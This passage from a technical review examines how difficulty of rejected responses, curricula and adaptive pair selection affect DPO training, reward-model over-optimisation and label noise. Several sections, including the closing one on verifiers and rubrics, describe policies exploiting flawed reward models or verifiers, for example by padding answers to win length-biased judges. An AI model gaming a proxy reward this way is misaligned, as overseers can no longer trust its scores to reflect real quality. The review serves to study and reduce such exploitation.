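In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but found a stronger effect of the gap, in the opposite direction. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored responses from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 9. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average result over six benchmarks, 1.29 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points above pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On this evidence, negatives that are too easy hurt performance more than negatives that are too hard.

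However, the three groups of pairs differed in more than their gaps. A gap of 4 or more only occurs on prompts where at least one model did badly, so the groups contained different prompts. He, Zhang and colleagues found separately that prompts on which models' scores varied little gave better training data. The chosen responses may also have differed in quality. Quality mattered when the team kept the distribution of gaps the same, as pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. Pan and colleagues' comparison tests the gap more cleanly because it keeps the chosen responses fixed.

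Random rejected responses are an extreme case of easy negatives. In a 2026 study of DPO on clinical tasks, random negatives drove the training loss towards zero, and DPO did worse than supervised training on two of the three models. A model can often distinguish a random response from a good one by its topic, so a loss near zero doesn't necessarily mean it has learned any medicine.

#### Who wrote the rejected response

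The source of the rejected response can matter more than its score. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the policy itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. No change in the quality of the rejected response had helped that much. When the chosen responses were poorer, the same mixture added only 1.9 percentage points.

But the benefit disappears if the source gives away the label. He, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to combine the policy's own responses with those of other models, always using half of each:

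| Chosen response | Rejected response | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 34.7 |
| Policy's own | Other models' | 27.6 |
| Other models' | Policy's own | 15.9 |

In the second and third rows, the policy can lower its loss by learning to recognise who wrote a response, without learning what makes it good. The paper calls the third result a catastrophic collapse, though 15.9 is slightly above the untrained model's score of 13.8. On LiveBench, another benchmark, the score did fall, from 24.3 before training to 19.3 after.

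Pan and colleagues also used only the policy's own responses as negatives in one experiment, with a good win rate of 37.6%. The results may differ because they generated new rejected responses as the policy changed, while the data in *AIR* stayed fixed. A fixed dataset keeps pushing the policy away from its old style even if it has stopped writing that way, whereas new negatives reflect how it writes now. Neither team tested this explanation.

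### Pairs that a model ranks wrongly

So far, difficulty has meant a small gap between two scores. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead measures it by validation loss, so a pair is difficult if a model trained on other pairs fails to predict its label. The paper averages this loss over three random splits of the dataset into halves.

Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. The team recorded the step at which a model permanently learned to separate each of 300 test pairs. The order was similar across 40 runs with four models and ten samples of training data, and it correlated with validation loss at about 0.93 for each model.

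They then trained the four models in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. In the sorted runs, quality rose at first, then fell once training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Shuffling the easy pairs gave about the same results as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

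The judge for these curves was ArmoRM, itself a reward model. Leaving out the difficult pairs also raised scores on the main benchmarks, which use language models as judges. Selective DPO, the method Gao, Li and colleagues propose, trains on the easiest half of the pairs, ordered from easy to hard. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.5% under ordinary DPO to 28.9% for a Mistral model, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. Correcting for length reduces the gains to 12 and 6.7 percentage points, and the team acknowledges that the method favours longer answers. The figures for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may account for some of the gain.

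#### Wrong labels or too little capacity?

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn, and that wrong labels are not the main problem. When they tested this by swapping the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs, quality still fell.

This test can only rule out that most labels in the group are wrong. If half were wrong, swapping them all would still leave half wrong, and if 30% were wrong, swapping would raise the share to 70%. The second test is more informative because it changed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as mistakes. This raised the length-corrected win rates of ordinary DPO by just 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points, but the test depends on ArmoRM identifying the mistakes correctly.

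The published examples suggest that both problems occur. In the pairs near the point where quality began to decline, the labels look correct but the tasks are hard. One pair contrasts the correct sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012 with an incorrect one, and another requires a translation from Japanese into Filipino.

By contrast, the paper describes two of the three hardest pairs as mislabelled. One prompt asks only for punctuation, but the "chosen" response punctuates the text and then adds an essay on the coast of Alaska. The "rejected" response only punctuates the text.

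The printed examples are also inconsistent about style. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response imitates an excited child, with interjections such as "*giggle*". In one of the hardest pairs, the chosen response has a similar voice. A model that has learned from most of the data to avoid this style will get that pair wrong, however capable it is.

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from three sizes of Qwen2.5 model trained on pairs sorted from easy to hard. Quality peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Wrong labels alone wouldn't obviously explain why the larger models peaked later, since all three trained on the same dataset.

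But in a sorted run, using more of the data also means training for longer. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models held up better under prolonged DPO even when the data weren't sorted, so a later peak doesn't necessarily mean that larger models coped better with difficult pairs. The team's experiments with different learning rates weaken this alternative explanation. If the decline depended on how far the policy had moved, a lower rate should have delayed it, but it did not. However, those experiments used only a Mistral model. Training each Qwen model for just as long on easy pairs alone would separate the two explanations.

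Leaving out difficult pairs can also lower mathematics scores, which chat benchmarks alone would not show. The Mistral model trained on the easiest half scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 40.7% before preference training. Training on the easiest 60% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to correct answers given in the wrong format.

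### Favouring negatives that score close to the best

In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite of Selective DPO. Their method, hard preference sampling, draws one rejected response per prompt and favours those that score close to the best response. The probability of drawing a response is proportional to $e^{\gamma s}$, where $s$ is its score from a reward model. At $\gamma = 5$, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. In the experiments, however, $\gamma$ rose from −5 to 5 during training, so the method began with easy negatives and its results don't isolate the effect of hard ones.

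The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations about helpfulness and safety, with 100 extra responses per prompt. For comparison, they trained another model with ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the new method raised the average margin in implicit reward from 0.35 to 2.72. ArmoRM, which had no role in training, gave the two models' responses almost the same average score, 0.431 for ordinary DPO and 0.430 for the new method.

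Because of likelihood displacement, we can't infer what the model will write from a larger margin, although Zou and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model will produce fewer harmful responses.

Other judges preferred the new method. Qwen2.5-72B preferred the new method's responses to those of ordinary DPO in 58.7% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 13.6%, with the rest tied. Twenty human raters gave the new method an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for ordinary DPO, but this difference is small for a study with only 30 prompts. These results support moving away from the easy negatives of best-and-worst pairs, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues. They don't show that the hardest negatives are best, and the two methods also used different losses, which could explain some of the difference.

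### Why the results differ

Selective DPO and hard preference sampling use "hard" for different pairs, which is why their advice seems contradictory. When a model gives two responses equal implicit rewards, the validation loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. A higher loss means that the model ranks the pair in the opposite order to its label. The most difficult pairs for Selective DPO therefore contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data. In hard preference sampling, the hard responses have similar reward scores, and a model may still rank them correctly. Gao, Li and colleagues tested how well reward margins predicted validation loss and found that the margins of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped widely.

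The source of the chosen responses may explain another disagreement. Moving the rejected response close to the top lowered Pan and colleagues' results by only about 3 percentage points, but Xiao and colleagues' by about 20. Pan and colleagues' policy could improve by imitating responses from other models. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the policy generated both responses, so it had less to gain from imitation. A rejected response at $\mu+\sigma$ is also better than about 84% of the policy's responses (if scores are normally distributed), so training pushes the policy away from some of its best responses.

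Label accuracy probably matters too, but none of these experiments measured its effect separately. Small gaps in reward-model scores may reflect the model's errors, in which case near-ties would look unhelpful even if subtle differences in quality were worth learning. None of them tested hard negatives whose labels a program had checked, like the two proofs about odd integers, so the advice to avoid small gaps in reward-model scores may not apply to such negatives.

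The results on score gaps are also limited to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If Gao, Li and colleagues are right about capacity, larger models should benefit from harder pairs than those that worked best in these experiments.

### Final scores and training curves

A higher final win rate can come from faster learning, better chosen responses or less over-optimisation. To tell them apart, we would need both the proxy signal and a gold signal at several points during training. None of the five experimental papers reports both:

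| Study | Measure of difficulty | Main judge of quality | Quality during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Position in the range of reward-model scores | Language model | Not reported; training loss only |
| Pan and colleagues | Gap in reward-model score | Language model and tests with set answers | Not reported |
| He, Zhang and colleagues | Gap in a language model's grades | Six benchmarks | Not reported |
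| Gao, Li and colleagues | Validation loss | Reward model for the curves, language models for final scores | Reported |
| Zou and colleagues | Closeness in reward-model score | Reward model, language model and people | Not reported |

Xiao and colleagues found that training loss and final win rate both fell as they drew more answers per prompt, which comes close to showing over-optimisation. But each number of answers produced a different dataset, and best-and-worst pairs are easier to separate when there are more answers to choose from, so we would expect a lower loss even if the policy were not exploiting anything. Comparing the final points of separate runs also doesn't show whether quality peaked and then declined within any of them.

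In the sorted runs of Gao, Li and colleagues, quality rose and then fell within a single run. The runs don't show whether the implicit reward kept improving during the decline, and the pairs became harder as training went on. If the implicit reward also got worse on held-out pairs, the model may have been learning from bad or unsuitable examples rather than over-optimising a proxy.

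## Does changing the difficulty of negatives during training help?

Some schedules produce better final models. In the best-controlled experiment, training on easy pairs before hard ones beat the same training in random order. In self-rewarding training, taking rejected answers from an old model worked better than letting them improve along with the policy. We don't know whether either schedule delays over-optimisation, because neither experiment compared the proxy signal with a gold signal at equal KL divergence.

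### Schedules, planned and unplanned

For the prompt about odd integers, an *easy-to-hard* schedule trains on three rejected answers in order: the paragraph on the Pythagoreans, the argument from examples, and the proof that reuses $k$. A *hard-to-easy* schedule reverses this order. The simplest versions of both rank the pairs before training starts, so the order doesn't respond to what the policy has learned.

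*Adaptive selection* re-measures difficulty during training. At each step, developers compute the policy's current loss on a batch of pairs and train on only some of them. They can keep the high-loss pairs to concentrate training on what the policy gets wrong, or keep the low-loss pairs to avoid labels that look suspect. DPO already favours high-loss pairs mildly, because its weight $\sigma(-m)$ is larger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

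A *minimum margin* excludes pairs whose two responses score too close together. On a fixed dataset with fixed scores, developers apply this filter once. When the policy writes new pairs during training, the margin acts as a schedule, because fewer pairs meet it as the policy's answers become more alike. *Anchored negatives* come from an old, frozen copy of the model, so they don't change as the policy improves.

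Negatives can also get harder without anyone planning it. If each round of online training pairs the policy's best answer with its worst, the rejected answers improve as the policy does. For example, once the policy stops writing about the Pythagoreans when asked for a proof, the only negatives left are flawed proofs.

### Why the gap closes

Better answers alone don't bring the two responses in a preference pair closer together. Suppose the policy writes seven answers to each prompt, their quality is normally distributed, and a perfect judge picks the best and the worst. The two differ by 2.7 standard deviations on average, and that gap stays the same if every answer improves by the same amount.

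Yet the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers can shrink during training. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and had GPT-4o-mini grade the chosen and rejected answers from each round. The difference between the grades shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two answers also grew more similar, which supports the paper's explanation that training had made the answers less varied.

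Two other causes could have contributed. Grades on a five-point scale have less room to differ near the top. The model may also have become worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. If the correlation between its grades and quality is $\rho$, the expected gap in quality is $2.7\rho$ standard deviations, so a fall in $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.1 would shrink the gap ninefold without any loss of variety. Such a decline in grading would be a symptom of over-optimisation, but the published measurements can't distinguish it from a real narrowing of quality.

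A narrower gap makes labels less reliable. Suppose the gold margin fell ninefold, from 1.8 to 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of wrong labels would rise from 14% to 45%. These margins are invented, and a difference in GPT-4o-mini's grades is not a Bradley-Terry margin. A judge biased towards length would make further errors when the longer answer was worse. Judging therefore becomes hardest late in training, when the policy has also moved furthest from its starting point.

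### Taking negatives from the past and chosen answers from the future

Temporal Self-Rewarding, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to keep the gap open from both sides. They first fine-tune a base model to answer questions and grade answers. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
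2. The current model's highest-graded answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the initial model's lowest-graded answer, unless the current model's own worst answer has an equal or lower grade.
3. DPO trains a temporary successor to the current model on these pairs.
4. The successor writes seven more answers, which the current model grades. If the best of them has a higher grade than the chosen response, it replaces it. The rejected response stays the same.
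5. DPO trains the current model again, from where it stood at the start of the round, on the revised pairs. The developers discard the successor.

The team compared two rounds of the new method with four of ordinary self-rewarding, because each round of the new method needs two DPO runs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, the new method had a win rate of 29.44% and the ordinary method 19.69%. Correcting for length reduces the difference from 9.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

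The team also tested old-model negatives without the successor. Arranging the uncorrected win rates by the number of DPO runs makes the comparison fairer:

| DPO runs completed | Ordinary self-rewarding | Old-model negatives only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | – |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | – |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

(The paper's tables disagree on the length-corrected rate after the first full round, giving 20.48% in one place and 24.08% in another, but they agree on the uncorrected rates.)

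Easier negatives account for nearly all of the gain in this table. As expected, their advantage grows once the current model diverges from the initial model. In the first run the two models are the same, so the only change is that the rejected answer is the worst of fourteen instead of the worst of seven, and the win rates are almost equal.

The successor's answers added 0.4 points to the final win rate, or 2.2 after correction for length. They did make each update more productive. Starting from the same initial model, one update with the successor's answers as the chosen responses reached 19.07%, compared with 11.61% without them. But producing those answers takes an extra DPO run, and using that run for another ordinary round gave roughly the same benefit. No version of the experiment combined the successor's answers with ordinary negatives, so we can't tell their effect alone.

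The benefit varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 18.1% under ordinary self-rewarding to 35.9%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

#### Small gradients or bad labels?

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of vanishing gradients. They prove that the difference between the two responses' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their internal representations, but the constant depends on the pair. They also measured the angle between the representations, which can be small while the distance is large, and didn't measure the gradients.

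Ordinary self-rewarding kept improving as the gap narrowed. Its fourth round added 2.6 points to the win rate, more than the third round's 1.4. Less reliable labels could explain the slower progress even if the gradient didn't collapse, but the experiment doesn't test this either.

Old-model negatives could also help for a less welcome reason, by differing from new answers in more than quality. On AlpacaEval, the initial model's answers had an average length of 1,324, which rose to 1,789 after two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. If answers to the training prompts showed the same trend, pairing new answers with old ones would have widened the difference in length as well as in quality. The policy could then lower its loss by writing longer answers, or simply by writing less like its earlier version. He, Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when the source of a response revealed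 its label.

#### A second round that helped and hurt

The detailed results contain a hint of over-optimisation. The team ran the full method in seven configurations, five with different models as their own judges and two with separate judge models. In four of the seven, the second round raised the uncorrected win rate but lowered the length-corrected one.

The largest split came when AutoJ-13B, a separate frozen judge, supplied the grades. The uncorrected rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the corrected rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Arena-Hard scores rose from 14.7 to 22.4 over the same round, so the benchmarks give conflicting evidence about whether the model got worse. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same judge showed a smaller split in its last round. Keeping negatives easy evidently didn't prevent these splits, and longer answers seem the most likely cause.

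### From easy pairs to hard ones

Temporal Self-Rewarding changes which responses the policy trains on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their order. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that presents the same data in different orders.

A pair counts as hard if GPT-4 gives its two responses similar scores, and a prompt counts as hard if ten sampled answers to it differ widely in perplexity (how unlikely each text is under another language model). Splitting each measure of difficulty into three levels gives nine groups, and the policy trains on one group at a time.

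The best fixed order moves diagonally through the grid, so both kinds of difficulty increase together. In a self-paced version, the next group is the one whose held-out loss has fallen most. The crucial comparison is a run with the same nine stages but with pairs assigned to them at random. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback, the Arena-Hard scores were:

| Order of training | Arena-Hard |
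|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2% |
| Nine stages filled at random | 34.5% |
| Sorted by prompt difficulty only | 35.9% |
| Sorted by pair difficulty only | 38.5% |
| Sorted by both, diagonally | 41.2% |
| Self-paced | 41.8% |

Each figure is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of about one point. The order therefore made a real difference, but dividing training into stages brought no benefit by itself. The self-paced run's small lead over the diagonal order could be noise. Human judges preferred the diagonal model's answers to those of standard DPO in 58.3% of comparisons and judged them worse in 27.0%. A 70-billion-parameter model trained in the diagonal order scored 53.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.5% for standard DPO.

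#### Order can work like exclusion

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao, Li and colleagues, who found that leaving out difficult pairs mattered more than the order of the pairs. The learning rate may explain the difference. Li and colleagues raised it over the first tenth of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve. If one such curve covered the whole run, the learning rate in the last of nine equal stages averaged about 1% of its peak. In a random order, the model would have trained on the pairs from that stage at about 50% of the peak on average.

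Sorting would then have almost the same effect as leaving out the hardest ninth of the data. This is an inference from the training settings, and it is wrong if the learning rate restarted at each stage. Repeating the comparison with a constant learning rate would test this inference.

The paper's explanation is less convincing. It attributes the benefit to steadier gradients, arguing that near-ties have implicit margins close to zero, which make DPO's weights swing between almost 0 and almost 1. But a margin close to zero gives a weight close to 0.5. For example, margins between −0.5 and 0.5 give weights between 0.38 and 0.62. Taken literally, the paper's measurements also show noisier gradients for clear pairs than for ambiguous ones, the opposite of what the explanation implies.

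Li and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels at random. The diagonal model's score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, fell by 0.30 points, compared with 0.47 for standard DPO. They attribute the smaller drop to the schedule filtering out noise. But their measure of pair difficulty doesn't depend on which response is labelled as chosen, so flipping a label doesn't move the pair to a later stage. Real labelling errors, which are most common on near-ties, would mostly come late in the run, so the test with random flips provides little evidence about them.

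#### A moving reference

All the staged runs replaced the reference policy with the current policy whenever the current policy's KL divergence from the reference exceeded 0.05. Each replacement resets every implicit margin to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5, even for pairs the policy had already separated.

Frequent resets can hide a lot of drift. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten resets in the same direction could leave the policy at a divergence of about $0.05\times 10^2 = 5$ from its starting point, even though the running measure never went much above 0.05. The paper doesn't report total drift, and different orders may have triggered different numbers of resets. It tracks held-out DPO loss during training but measures quality only at the end, so the higher final scores could come from faster learning, a different amount of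 drift or a decline that started later.

### Keeping hard pairs but dropping the comparison

Developers can change what the model learns from the hardest pairs instead of delaying them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings. Its method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps, starting with the widest. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, ignoring the rejected ones.

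This should limit the harm from labelling errors. If the two responses differ by only 0.2 in gold quality and the label is wrong, the model imitates a response that is 0.2 worse than the alternative. Training doesn't push down the better response, and the pair can't cause the displacement described earlier.

The results are mixed. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on randomly ordered data. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO scored 20.4%.

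The uncorrected AlpacaEval rates suggest that sorting encouraged longer answers. The uncorrected rate was 7 points above the corrected one for standard DPO, but about 22 points above it for both MixDPO and Selective DPO, which also goes from easy to hard. Pang and colleagues report that the final imitation stage reduces the tendency towards long answers, but the tendency clearly remained in this model. A Mistral model showed no such difference, so the effect isn't general.

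MixDPO is also sensitive to where the DPO stage ends. When the team used imitation for about half the pairs instead of the hardest tenth, the corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Swapping the hardest tenth with the next-hardest tenth lowered it to 8.7%. The published standard errors cover only the benchmark's sampling error, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. During training, the team recorded loss, margins and ranking accuracy on easy, medium and hard datasets. These metrics show how well the model fitted the labels but not when its quality peaked.

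### Choosing pairs as the policy changes

A fixed order can't adjust for pairs that become easier or harder as the policy learns. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) presents SamS, which chooses 32 pairs from every batch of 64. A small network uses the policy's internal representation of each pair to predict how useful the pair will be for training. A second network estimates the error in that prediction and adds a bonus, so that SamS also selects pairs whose usefulness is uncertain.

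The networks learn from two measures of usefulness. One is the fall in DPO loss from one batch to the next. The other scores each pair separately:

$$g(m) + 1 - g\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the current implicit reward margin and $g$ rescales values to between 0 and 1. The score is highest for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin but whose chosen response it is unlikely to generate. SamS therefore tends to favour pairs that are easy as measured by the policy's own margin.

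The main comparisons were standard DPO and DPO on a random half of each batch. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates were:

| Starting model | Standard DPO | Random half | SamS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, 7 billion parameters | 26.8% | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

Adaptive selection beat training on a random half of the data for both models, so the gain doesn't come from using less data. With the Llama model, SamS did about as well as Selective DPO (a 41.7% win rate) and took a third of the computing time. Adding SamS to Selective DPO raised the win rate to 46.5%, which suggests that adaptive selection can still help after the hardest pairs are gone.

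In a separate test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Huang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 58% with standard DPO and 64% with SamS. This is good evidence that SamS resists random label errors. But accuracy here measures how well the implicit reward ranks existing responses, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it had little relation to the quality of what a model writes.

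#### Filtering errors can filter corrections

Preferring pairs that the policy already ranks correctly has a cost. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the policy ranks 80% of pairs correctly, independently of the labels. Out of 1,000 pairs:

| | Policy ranks the pair correctly | Policy ranks the pair wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 720 | 180 |
| Label is wrong | 80 | 20 |

The policy agrees with the label on 740 pairs, 720 where both are right and 20 where both are wrong. Training only on these would cut the share of wrong labels from 10% to under 3%, but it would also discard all 180 pairs that could correct the policy. Training only on the other 260 pairs would keep those 180, but 31% of the labels would be wrong.

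SamS's rule is less strict, because its other terms can favour a pair with a small or negative margin. The risk is greatest when the policy's mistakes share a cause. If the summariser has learned to prefer padding, pairs where a concise summary beats a padded one have low or negative margins, so SamS would tend to skip the evidence against padding.

The second term may add to this problem because longer responses usually have lower log probabilities, so the formula as written favours pairs with long chosen responses. With the Mistral model, SamS raised the uncorrected win rate by 11.3 points over standard DPO but the length-corrected rate by only 6.8, which is consistent with a preference for longer responses.

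### When a schedule might delay over-optimisation

The main results of all four papers are benchmark scores without the KL divergence at which each policy earned them. A schedule that produces a better model at the end of a run may have raised the peak in quality, moved it, or simply stopped the policy closer to it. The following entries are predictions from the mechanisms described so far, and none of these experiments tests them directly:

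| Schedule | Could delay the decline if | Could hasten it if |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | Labels on near-ties are unreliable and training slows before reaching them | Easy pairs teach a shortcut, such as length, that later pairs don't correct |
| Hard to easy | A program checks the labels, so the policy learns fine distinctions first | Near-ties carry mostly noise, which the policy fits while the learning rate is high |
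| Keep low-loss pairs | Label errors are scattered | The policy has already learned a false rule |
| Keep high-loss pairs | Labels are accurate | Wrong labels make up much of what remains |
| Minimum proxy margin | Small margins mostly reflect random error | The proxy badly overrates some responses, which then clear the bar easily |
| Old-model negatives | The judge can compare old and new answers reliably | The policy develops faults that the old model didn't have |
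| Unplanned hardening | The labeller learns from outside judgements of the new answers | The labeller is frozen, or is the policy itself |

The similarity of the responses matters because separating a close pair can require a large parameter change. In the earlier linear model, a pair whose features differed a tenth as much needed a change ten times as large. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so such a pair could use about 100 times as much divergence for the same gain in margin. This would favour training on well-separated pairs first if developers plan to stop at a fixed KL divergence. The argument doesn't apply to responses that are close in quality but have very different features, such as two valid proofs by different methods.

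Divergence also matters because, if training on a fixed dataset leaves the hard pairs until last, the policy may have diverged too far by then to generate similar responses. Correct labels on those pairs would then refine distinctions between responses that have become rare, while no labels would cover the responses the policy now tends to generate. Training on hard pairs first avoids this, but is only worthwhile if their labels are good enough. None of the four experiments included a hard-to-easy run, so we can't tell which effect is stronger.

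In online training, whether to use old or current negatives depends on whether the labeller is updated. Suppose the initial summariser wrote short, incomplete summaries and the current one writes complete but padded ones. The labeller can correctly prefer the padded summary to the old one every time, and training on those pairs will still encourage padding. Only comparing a padded summary with a concise, complete one would discourage padding, and both would have to come from the current summariser or a better writer.

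A frozen judge with a length bias may label that hard pair wrongly, but if people label it, it is among the most useful pairs in the dataset. Wolf and colleagues' finding that labels on a policy's later responses improve the next reward model supports this. Negatives from an old model therefore seem best suited to self-rewarding loops, in which nobody outside the model can label the close comparisons. If the labeller keeps learning from people, using these negatives could remove the pairs that would expose a new fault.

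## Can hard examples make a reward model harder to exploit?

Hard examples can make a reward model harder to exploit, and they often let a policy train for longer before its quality declines, but they haven't eliminated over-optimisation. In the most direct test, a policy still over-optimised a repaired reward model, mostly by exploiting faults the repair had not covered.

### Hard negatives for the labeller

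So far, rejected responses have served to train the policy. They can also train the reward model that labels the policy's responses. The most useful hard negative is then a response that the reward model overrates, such as a padded summary that scores higher than a concise, complete one. Developers can use such responses to repair the reward model in five steps:

1. Find responses that the reward model seems to overrate.
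2. Check that they really are bad.
3. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with a better response to the same prompt.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs.
5. Train a new policy against the retrained model and measure its quality with a gold signal.

These pairs strongly affect training because the reward model's loss, like DPO's, gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A mislabelled pair that the check misses gets the same high weight.

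An overrated response does little harm, even if its score is huge, when training never leads the policy to write it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same policy against several deliberately degraded verifiers and scored every response with an exact verifier for comparison. The policy exploited a verifier when that verifier overrated behaviour the policy could reach.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

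In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask which of a proxy's errors do the most damage. They measure gold quality on a scale where the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is mostly a choice of units, because any continuous measure of quality can be converted into percentiles.

Their other assumptions are more restrictive. The proxy score is a function $f$ of gold quality alone, and the proxy scores are also uniform between 0 and 1. The proxy can therefore put responses in the wrong order, but it can't change the spread of the scores. Under these assumptions, the ideal policy's KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, and its gold quality is a weighted average over proxy scores $u$:

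$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $q$, the inverse of $f$, gives the gold quality of a response with proxy score $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight on that score. The exponential gives most of the weight to high proxy scores, especially when $\beta$ is small.

Suppose the proxy ranks responses correctly except that it reverses the order of the best fraction $c$. A response with gold quality $r$ above $1-c$ gets a score of $2-c-r$. For $c=10\%$, the best response scores 0.9, and a response at the 90th percentile scores 1. As the KL penalty approaches zero, the ideal policy concentrates on the response with the highest proxy score, so its gold quality approaches percentile $1-c$. That is the 90th percentile for $c=10\%$ and the 50th for $c=50\%$, which is no better than the reference policy's average.

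The formula gives these average gold percentiles along the way:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Best 10% reversed | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66 | 66 | 60 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95 | 92 | 55 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99 | 91 | 51 | 99 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 100 | 90 | 50 | 100 |

Reversing the ranking of the best half of responses eventually undoes the whole gain, whereas doing the same to the worst half soon stops mattering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-quality responses, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide training.

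In the column for the best 10%, quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls only to the 90th, so confusing excellent responses with very good ones does little harm. Quality collapses only if poor responses score near the top. Suppose a proxy gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses and ranks all the others correctly below them. It still ranks the excellent responses correctly, but without a KL penalty the policy settles at the 1st percentile. A safe reward model must therefore also rank bad responses below good ones.

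The theorem also leaves out a common kind of error. It assumes the proxy score depends only on quality, so a padded summary and a concise one of equal quality must get the same score. Real reward models score them differently, and a policy can exploit the difference.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then revise it to distinguish between pairs of answers. In one medical example, two answers tied at 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric added criteria, including one about urgent imaging, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

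"Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more diverse set of great answers came from 16 leading models. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on each set of rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini marking the criteria. On health questions, the trained models had these win rates against Qwen3-8B, an already fine-tuned version of the same model:

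| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. With rubrics revised using four diverse pairs, the decline began only late in training. This is direct evidence that harder comparisons can delay over-optimisation, although the plots show quality against training steps rather than KL divergence.

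Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the differences between rubrics. But flaws in GPT-4.1's judgement wouldn't show up in the win rates. The order was nearly the same on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, which makes the result more credible.

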